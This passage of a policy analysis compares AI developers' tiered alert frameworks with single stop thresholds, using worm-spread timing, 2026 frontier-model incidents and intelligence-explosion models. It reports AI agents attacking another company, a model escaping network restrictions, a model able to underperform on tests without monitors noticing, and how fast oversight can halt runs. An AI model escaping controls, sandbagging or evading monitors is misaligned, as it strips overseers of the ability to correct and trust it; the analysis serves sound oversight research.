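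An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001. It would have taken about two hours to grow from one of those triggers to the next, long enough for the same one-hour response. Slammer is thus the clearest case here of a hazard outrunning staged warnings. It also did damage, although it carried no instructions to destroy anything. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) mentions failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle.

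Moore, Shannon and colleagues had simulated in *Internet Quarantine* whether an automatic stop could contain a worm. They modelled 360,000 vulnerable machines and a worm like Code Red that tried ten addresses per second. They ran each case at least 100 times and judged it by an outcome so bad that only 5% of runs were worse. They first assumed that every uninfected machine took part in the defence and that all received each alert at the same time.

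One defence blocked all traffic from machines known to be infected. It had to react within 20 minutes to keep infections to 1% after 24 hours. The other defence recognised the worm's code and blocked it from any source. It could take up to two hours to react because one example of the worm was enough to block every copy, whereas the first defence had to identify each newly infected machine.

The time available shrank roughly in proportion to the worm's speed. At 100 addresses per second, the code-recognising defence had 18 minutes to limit infections to 10%. At 1,000 per second, which approximates Slammer well, it had two minutes to contain the worm. With 360,000 targets among about 4.3 billion addresses, each infected machine would initially find a new victim about every 12 seconds, so infections would double about every 8.3 seconds. Two minutes is enough for a computer to detect a pattern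 and block it, but not for an administrator to read an alert, agree with colleagues and change the settings on thousands of networks.

In a more realistic simulation, the 100 best-connected internet providers blocked the worm on 99.7% of the routes between networks. Against a worm trying 100 addresses per second, even an almost instant reaction could not keep infections below 18%, because the worm kept spreading through the remaining 0.3%. Against a worm as slow as Code Red, a two-hour reaction by the 40 best-connected providers kept infections below 5%.

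A single automatic threshold might therefore have contained Slammer if it had acted within about two minutes on nearly every network, but one that needed human approval would have failed in the same way as a ladder. Moore and colleagues also discuss limiting how quickly each computer could contact new addresses. Such a limit on every computer could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten. With a tenfold slowdown, Slammer would have doubled about every 85 seconds, and the two-minute deadline for containing it would have become about twenty minutes.

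## AI alert tiers and how fast they have been crossed so far

Each AI developer sets the tiers of its own alert ladder, tests its own models and decides when a model has reached a trigger. New laws in California and the European Union affect these plans. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained how its practices fit those laws, but it still bases its handling of the most serious risks on its own ladder.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tiers for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. A *High* model could make an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A *Critical* model could open an unprecedented route to harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development. The tiers depend on what a model could do, so they can take effect before anyone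 has been hurt.

OpenAI's ladder also had low and medium tiers until April 2025, when the company dropped them because it had not used them in practice. It now promises to start work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. The emergency director at a nuclear plant can act early in much the same way.

### Triggers for AI that speeds up AI research

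Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Google DeepMind describes its tiers, called *critical capability levels*, in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The table uses the framework's third version, from September 2025.

| Developer and tier | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security |
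| OpenAI, Critical | An AI research scientist of superhuman ability, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards good enough for this tier |
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams | A public report on the risks and the safeguards against them |
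| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with a higher level of security |

OpenAI's High tier is partly a signal to prepare for its Critical tier, which OpenAI expects to require large investments in safety research, operations and security. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress on these by the time a model reaches High.

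The second Critical trigger is slow by design, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. It requires a faster pace of progress sustained for "several months", and OpenAI's example of that pace is four weeks for an advance like the one from its o1 model to o3. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's models would advance by about three generations before the trigger was met, which would have taken 15 months at the 2024 pace. The other trigger, a superhuman AI researcher, is meant to give earlier notice.

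Anthropic's policy is now the least like a stop threshold. The company used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company dropped that promise in the 2026 rewrite and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

### How often the developers test

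In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and at least every three months. It set the alarm a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level, so this *safety buffer* was wider than the fourfold interval between tests.

Because the buffer was larger than the gap between tests, a model that passed one test should not have been able to reach the dangerous level before the next. But a model that scored just below the alarm could have four times the effective compute by the next test, leaving only a further 1.5-fold increase before the dangerous level. Anthropic could accept that because it had also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. The arrangement also assumed that danger rises in step with effective compute, which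 nobody could guarantee.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with an informal forecast by staff of how much a model might improve before the next full round of tests. A full round was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements made after the main training. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

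Google DeepMind keeps a safety buffer by setting alert thresholds below its critical levels. If progress becomes too fast for the buffer, the company can test more often or lower those thresholds. This rule is sensible for an accelerating hazard, but it works only if someone notices the acceleration in time.

OpenAI tests every leading model it plans to release, and any AI agent that substantially advances the state of the art, even one that only OpenAI staff will use. A major change to a released model, such as letting customers retrain it, can also require new tests. During development, OpenAI picks a point for testing if its forecasts suggest the unfinished model could already pose a severe risk. It sets no fixed interval between tests.

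OpenAI runs automated tests first. If the scores pass preset levels or look doubtful, its Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find ways to draw out more capability. When tests are far apart, a steady rise in capability can also look like a skipped tier, as in the hospital that screened its patients once a week.

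### Seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers provide the best public record so far of AI models moving up through alert levels. A model is rated High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting security flaws useful to attackers. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

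| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for the first time |
| 11 to 13 July | AI agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that a new model, Astra, is Critical |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |

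The February designation was a precaution, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The August announcement was also precautionary. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The September declaration was a firm finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert-led tests in which the model broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

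OpenAI went from High to Critical in 208 days without skipping a tier, measured between the two declarations. The actual crossings could have been closer together, for example if the February model had not yet reached High.

A model may also have reached Critical earlier. Astra played no part in the July attack, and OpenAI rated Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network asked how a model that had escaped and attacked another company could fall short of Critical. The same article also included the view that Critical might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives control over the core of an operating system. If a model was already Critical on 11 July, the climb to that tier took about five months.

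It is harder to judge whether OpenAI had finished its response to High. The company strengthened its protections against misuse with each release, and its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July attack. Its research systems had less protection, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring had not covered every training and test run in which models used tools. That looks like a partial overrun, although the High tier required safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour only for large-scale internal use.

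### What work OpenAI stopped

Much of the paused work involved *reinforcement learning*, in which a model improves by trial and error and receives rewards for good results.

| Work | What prompted the pause | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | OpenAI soon restored a limited form, then cleared other work case by case |
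| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack, and concern about models' growing abilities | Two weeks |
| Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | The finding of 7 August | A significant amount was still paused on 18 August |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The same concerns | Until 28 August |
| Training and testing of the most capable models | An escape from network restrictions on 20 September | 11 days |

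OpenAI's written policy for the Critical tier is to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. In practice, it paused some work, then restarted its largest run four days before the declaration. To OpenAI's credit, acting on early evidence shortened the effective response time. But outsiders could not easily tell whether the safeguards were good enough. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet written the standard for Critical, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached that tier. On 18 August 2026, when Astra had possibly already reached Critical, OpenAI was still planning a revision.

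The pauses also led to faster controls. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects worrying activity, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm; otherwise, they should pause the activity. A newer control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. Almost all of the hour or so between detection and a halt is therefore spent checking and deciding. In July, OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to trace it to its own agents.

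Monitoring on this scale is expensive. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches.

### Checkpoints added since September

OpenAI's later changes concern when work may continue. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually be as thorough as the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits this is difficult because each new level of AI capability can bring surprises.

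On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider system that divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. Engineers call such a check a *hold point*, because work stops until the review is done. OpenAI has also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

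Outside organisations now have a larger role in assessing models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to unreleased models, training data and staff. METR will study monitoring and the model's behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An assessor watching a training run may notice that a model has crossed a tier months before pre-release tests would detect it.

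InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the initial training of new leading models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on how close AI is to the triggers for speeding up its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February and 26% in August. A person still supervises the work that Claude leads.

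Going from 1% to 26% takes 4.7 doublings, so the share doubled at least once every 39 days or so over those six months. That pace cannot last long, because two more doublings would take the share past 100%.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led. Models can rate far more work than people could read, but a model may misjudge its own contribution, and the company has a commercial interest in an impressive figure. The rise is too large for modest errors to cancel, but they could still matter a great deal when estimating the date a particular trigger was crossed.

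OpenAI uses a different measure. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's claim that its AI agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do.

Either figure is hard to compare with a trigger. OpenAI's Critical tier depends partly on how quickly one generation of models follows another. Agents that do three times as much work will not necessarily produce new generations three times as fast, because some experiments must still wait for computing power and some of the extra work may be of little use.

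### Readings at the top of the scale

A ladder also needs instruments that can distinguish its upper tiers. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes it half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. It had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

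The developers do not write their triggers in hours, but if one did, with tiers at 20 and 40 hours, METR's tasks could not reliably show whether a model had reached neither tier, only the first, or both. The Nuclear Energy Institute's rule against "off-scale high" thresholds deals with a related problem.

OpenAI had the same problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how much more a model could do. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. It then relied on experts to judge whether Astra was Critical. OpenAI took 25 days from its first warning to the declaration. If the next rise through the tiers is faster, that kind of investigation will take up a larger share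 of the time between them.

Models may also learn to hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors noticing, though OpenAI had set out to make it evade them. There is no evidence here that Astra hid its abilities on its own initiative, and in other tests it respected safety restrictions more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But the result makes a low score less reassuring, and Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

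Independent tests would help, but they have not covered every tier equally. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that no outside organisation evaluated GPT-5.5 for its ability to improve AI, although several tested its biological and cyber capabilities.

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a common series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The thresholds would be based largely on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief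 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published eight days earlier.

Perplexity would avoid the problem of a perfect score, because no model can predict text perfectly. But according to InfoCom, Pachocki accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changed, and the trigger would not go off. OpenAI has published its own values over time, but it calculated them with internal software, and nobody outside the company can verify them.

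### Deciding how far to escalate an AI incident

The developers' tiers rank what a model could do. Governments also need a way to decide which incidents are serious enough to involve other countries. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method with three outcomes. *Escalate* means countries need to coordinate a response, *alert* means they should share information or offer support, and *discard* means no international response is needed.

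Assessors reach an outcome by working through eight criteria in order. They first check whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the rules. The third criterion triggers immediate escalation if an AI system has helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, if someone has stolen a model's *weights* (the numbers that make it work), or if a developer has lost control. The remaining criteria cover links with earlier incidents, the severity of the harm, its spread across borders, whether it is permanent, and near misses.

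The gate follows a direct-entry rule of the World Health Organization (WHO). Under its International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of influenza that infects people. A country that waited for deaths to mount might lose its chance to contain the disease.

Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, give a further reason for applying the rule to AI. A developer may detect that someone has stolen its weights but be unable to see what the thief does with them. Yet California's law counts such a theft as a critical safety incident only once it leads to death, injury or property damage, so the wait for harm adds to the response time.

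Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hacking with the help of Claude; sexualised fake images made with the Grok chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted where AI systems would learn from it |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an AI agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
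| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The immediate gate worked as intended for the hacking campaign, but the fake images did not pass through it. People were making about 6,700 of them an hour at the peak, yet they met the criteria only when the assessors treated many small incidents as one large one. The assessors handled the psychological harm the same way. Neither case reached the required severity in any single category on the numerical scale that Gomez and colleagues used, so the decision to escalate seems to have rested partly on judgement.

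The ricin case shows a possible weakness in the order of the questions. Weapons assistance should lead to immediate escalation, but assessors must first establish that AI was involved, which nobody had confirmed in this case. Escalation can therefore be delayed for weeks while they investigate. The Hugging Face attack had a similar delay, since OpenAI could not have reported a loss of control over its agents before 20 July, when it learned that they were responsible.

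Ten incidents are too few to show how often the criteria would fail, and Gomez and colleagues chose both the criteria and the cases. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of the cases differently.

Lasting, widespread harms, such as those to chatbot users, may need a trigger based on change. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger based only on whether such harm exists would always be active. An abnormal rise would be more informative, as with the rate triggers in reactors. To detect one, developers would have to agree on what to count and measure it continuously, but so far they have published only occasional snapshots.

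## How long an intelligence explosion would stay between tiers

OpenAI's models took 208 days to move from its High cybersecurity tier to Critical, while people still did or directed most of the research behind them. If AI systems took over that research, another advance of the same size might take only weeks. It might instead take longer than before, if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than the AI researchers' abilities. The outcome depends largely on how much progress a given amount of research produces.

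### The return to research

Researchers at Forethought use a model built around *software efficiency*, which is how much capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Better algorithms, cleaner data and more efficient training methods raise it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the computing power needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, software efficiency doubled about every nine months.

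Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time researchers double the total research done so far. To double efficiency once, they must multiply that total by 2^(1/*r*), which is 1.41 when *r* = 2. If they start with a total of 100 units of research, efficiency doubles at 141 units, again at 200 and again at 283. The three doublings take 41, 59 and 83 units of new research, each 1.41 times as much as the one before.

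Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. When efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but the AI researchers do it at twice the speed:

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

At *r* = 1 the ratio is 1, and progress continues at a constant rate. At *r* = 2 it is about 0.71, so each doubling is shorter than the last, as in the earlier example of an accelerating hazard. At *r* = 0.7 it is about 1.35, and progress slows even though AI systems do all the work.

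Chan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1, which is the boundary between steady progress and acceleration. They reason that software efficiency and research effort (people and computing power) have both roughly tripled each year.

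Both figures come from years when people did nearly all the research, and *r* could change once AI systems do it. Eventually *r* must fall as software approaches its physical limits.

Small differences in *r* greatly change the model's results. The table shows when progress becomes ten times as fast as at the start. It uses two starting speeds because published estimates of the yearly gain in software efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold.

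| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Time taken if efficiency starts by tripling each year | Time taken if it starts by growing tenfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1,000,000-fold | 4.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 1,000-fold | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 130-fold | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |

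Chan and colleagues estimate that progress would become ten times faster in about 1.5 years, which is well inside this range. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They assume that AI has fully automated the research, that *r* stays at the estimated levels, and that nothing else slows progress.

The third column gives reason for caution about the low end of the range. At *r* = 1.2, software would have to become a million times more efficient before progress was ten times as fast. If the ceiling on efficiency were lower than that, the acceleration would end before progress reached that speed. At *r* = 1.9, a 130-fold gain would be enough, which is less than a fifth of the gain developers have made since GPT-2.

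*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the broader claim that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. This is harder to turn into dwell times because new technologies also need laboratory work, factories and supplies of materials. Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed these up much.

### How long each tier would last

Some of the developers' triggers depend on how fast AI is improving, so it helps to know how quickly that pace would rise. In this model, the time the pace takes to double once depends on *r* and the starting pace. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, for any *r* above 1.

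If a tenfold speed-up took 18 months, the pace would double after 10 months, then reach four times its starting level 5 months later, eight times after another 11 weeks, and sixteen times after a further 38 days. A ladder with a trigger at each doubling would give officials plenty of time in the first tier and almost none in the fourth.

OpenAI's slower Critical trigger for AI research, five times the 2024 pace sustained for several months, is of this kind. Suppose the pace at full automation were still what it was in 2024. Research would reach five times that pace in month 16. If OpenAI needed three months to confirm that the increase had lasted, it would finish in month 19, when the pace would be about twenty times the original. The model is least believable at such speeds, since some friction would probably have slowed the acceleration by then.

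A faster pace also shortens the time between tiers that depend on what a model can do. At ten times today's pace, the 208 days between OpenAI's High and Critical cyber tiers would shrink to 21. If OpenAI again needed 25 days to confirm a tier, as it did with Astra, it would still be confirming one tier when its models reached the next.

### Which responses would fit

The next table compares the same climb with the time that five responses take. The first two times come from OpenAI's recent practice. The third allows a board a reasonable three weeks to read the evidence and meet. The fourth is the five months governments took after Chernobyl to adopt a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which was quick for an international agreement. The last is for safeguards that take years to build.

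| Response | Time needed | Pace goes from 1× to 2× (10 months) | 2× to 4× (5 months) | 4× to 8× (11 weeks) | 8× to 16× (38 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check an alert and pause the activity | about 1 hour | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Expert tests to confirm a tier | 25 days | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| The same tests, then a board decision | 46 days | fits | fits | fits | too slow |
| The same tests, then an agreement between governments | about 6 months | fits | too slow | too slow | too slow |
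| New legal or physical safeguards | 2 years or more | too slow | too slow | too slow | too slow |

A slower explosion would make the most difference to the middle rows of the table. If the tenfold speed-up took 4.9 years, as in the slowest case above, the four tiers would last about 33, 16, 8 and 4 months. Governments would then have time to reach an agreement during any tier except the last. Safeguards that took two years to build could be completed only within the first tier.

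The estimate of how long an agreement would take is optimistic. In 1986 governments had just seen the Chernobyl reactor burn, and they were agreeing only to notify one another about accidents, a much smaller concession than limiting a technology they all want. Governments might move faster if they had already drafted the text and tested ways to verify compliance, which Chan and colleagues want them to do now.

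AI could speed up the responses too. In cybersecurity, both attack and defence are mostly digital, so Chan and colleagues expect defence could keep pace. Defence is harder in biology. AI might help to design viruses and vaccines equally well, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. A ladder for biological risks therefore needs earlier triggers than a ladder for cyber risks, even for the same model.

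No one knows how long some responses would take. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement that stays aligned with human intentions. If the upper tier requires a safeguard that doesn't exist yet, more time between tiers makes it more likely, but not certain, that researchers will develop it in time.

Chan and colleagues also suggest a speed limit on capabilities, which would fix the dwell time by rule. If regulators needed six months to respond at each tier, they could forbid developers from climbing more than one tier in six months. Regulators would still need measurements good enough to enforce the limit.

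### When the fast climb might begin

The 18 months in the example start when AI has fully automated AI research. There are rough forecasts for the steps before that:

| Step | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI routinely does research tasks that take staff days | September 2026 | OpenAI's report on its own systems |
| AI does research projects that take months | mid-2028 | Tentative extrapolation of recent trends |
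| AI could build its own successor with no human involvement | by the end of 2028 | One forecaster's estimate, at a probability of more than 60% |

Chan and colleagues cite the extrapolation. Clark (2026) makes the last forecast in *Automating AI Research* and calls it a reluctant view. The first gap is about 21 months, which is long enough for tests, a board decision and even an international agreement. The second is about six months at most, but this is a rough estimate because the two dates come from different methods.

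Other forecasters expected less. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. The survey is more than a year old, and AI has taken over much more research since then.

These forecasts are compatible because acceleration depends on what the research achieves as well as who does it. AI could do all the research by 2028 and progress could still fail to speed up if *r* were below 1 or computing power ran short.

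Experts disagree even about the first part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. Some observers saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no more people, computing power or data from outside, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. This requires a strong enough chain of three effects: better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI increases the research effort, and more research effort improves the software.

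They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Given their estimates of the other two effects, the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

The paper then compares Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been roughly ninefold.

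A loop of this strength slows down unless computers or people are added from outside. Each time software efficiency doubled, research effort would grow by only about half, but the next doubling would need twice as much research, so it would take about a third longer than the last. Actual progress hasn't slowed this way because companies keep buying computers and hiring people.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point, far below the threshold.

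The threshold is uncertain, though. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. If the higher estimate were right and research effort grew no faster, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The fourfold gain would then be enough, but the twofold gain would not. The calculation is therefore reasonable evidence that the loop is still too weak, but two disputed inputs could reverse that conclusion.

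The loop seems to be getting stronger. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research. The models released in 2025 chose better half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview chose better 64% of the time. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to devote so much computing power to help it found useless, though this shows the value it expects from the help rather than the results.

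Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Even so, they think the latest systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

### What could stretch the time between tiers

A shortage of computing power is probably the most serious obstacle to a fast climb, because a million AI researchers would have to share the same machines to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to final training runs.

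How badly this would slow them depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If tests must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can predict from a tiny model how an idea will work on a large one, they can run many more tests. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed and want developers to release more data.

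A related problem is that some algorithms help large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that progress in the main stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at a small scale. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once developers stopped adding computing power. Past data can't settle this, because companies were building ever-larger models and had reason to look for methods that suited large models. AI researchers with a fixed supply of computers might look for different methods.

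AI could also speed up only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such *growth spurts*, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls on whatever AI cannot improve. A model might then pass through one tier quickly and stay in the next for a long time.

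This could mislead officials in either direction. If they had just been overrun at one tier, they might expect the same at the next and order a costly emergency halt. If the previous spurt had ended on its own, they might assume the next one would too.

Progress may also be uneven between subjects. AI can practise programming, mathematics and other tasks whose answers a computer can check, but in biology it often needs slow or expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration limited to these checkable tasks is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. A model could then move quickly through the tiers for cyberattacks and AI research while its biological tier hardly changed, and a single alert level for AI as a whole would hide the difference.

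Growth can also come from outside the software loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more computers, which produce more capable AI. This loop is slower than the software loop because companies take years to build chip factories and data centres. Local opposition can slow it further, and led companies to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If software progress depends on extra computing power, such delays would keep AI at every tier for longer.

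### A jump inside one training run

The calculation so far has treated progress as smooth, but capability rises in steps because each new model takes weeks or months to train. Chan and colleagues put the largest training runs at 3 months or more and list them among the frictions that could slow an explosion. But they also note that the capability gap between generations could grow, which would make a new model more likely to skip a tier on an alert ladder.

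Suppose every new model needs a 3-month training run. At today's pace, each model brings about 3 months of progress. At ten times today's pace, it would bring 30 months' worth, enough to cross more than four gaps as wide as the one between OpenAI's High and Critical cyber tiers. If the developer tested only finished models, a new model's first result might be several tiers above the previous model's.

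Whether that is direct entry depends on what happened during the run. If capability rose steadily over the 3 months, the unfinished model passed through every tier, and the developer could have detected this with more frequent tests. At that speed, the model would spend three weeks between High and Critical. Weekly tests would catch it there about three times, but a 25-day investigation would still finish too late.

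If one dangerous skill appeared suddenly, there would be no middle stage for tests to find, and the developer would need its safeguards ready before the run began.

The available evidence mostly favours a gradual climb. Scores on the Epoch index have risen by roughly the same amount each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, over a very wide range of model sizes. Successive versions can also score similarly, as with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores only one point more than Opus 4.7. But an index is an average, so it could hide a sudden gain in one skill, just as the Dow hid the collapse of individual shares in 2010. Versions released close together are also weak evidence of what a completely new training run might bring.

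A major discovery could produce a real jump. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI research system that finds a way for models to learn from very little data and keep learning while people use them. Progress previously confined to programming and mathematics might then spread quickly to many other subjects. Past scores are poor evidence about such a jump because they come from models without the discovery.

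Working around long training runs could make progress smoother. Developers can improve the same model repeatedly after its main training, which breaks one large step into several smaller ones and lets testers measure the model after each one. They can also make training more efficient, which makes the steps smaller if they use the gain to finish sooner, but larger if they keep the run at 3 months and train a stronger model.

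Tests on partly trained models would provide the most direct evidence. If developers published results from several points in each large training run, outsiders could see whether dangerous skills usually build up over weeks or appear between two consecutive tests. They could also see whether the gains between tests were growing from one run to the next, which would be an early sign that the tiers were too close together.

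## A single stop threshold or a ladder for AI

If AI research accelerates, the upper tiers of a ladder may each last only a few weeks. One answer is to replace the tiers with a single point at which development must stop. The alternative is to keep the tiers and use the early ones to prepare for a stop. Researchers, companies and the state of California have proposed versions of both.

### Arguments for a single threshold

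With a single threshold, people make fewer decisions under pressure. If expert tests and a board decision take 46 days per tier, as in the earlier estimate, four tiers take 184 days, and much of the work falls to the same people. With one threshold, they go through the process once. They can also agree on the halt months ahead, so on the day they only have to decide whether the model has reached the threshold.

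This saves time only if the agreement holds. Halting a leading company's research could cost billions of dollars, so its managers would have a strong reason to question the test result. If the evidence were doubtful, they would find it much easier to order weekly testing than a halt. One large decision may therefore take longer than several small ones, unless the halt is automatic or someone outside the company orders it.

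A single stop threshold might also prevent people from gradually accepting more danger, because passing one tier without disaster can make the next seem less alarming. Anthropic has since dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before declaring Astra Critical. Competition could explain both decisions, so they are weak evidence that tiers make people complacent.

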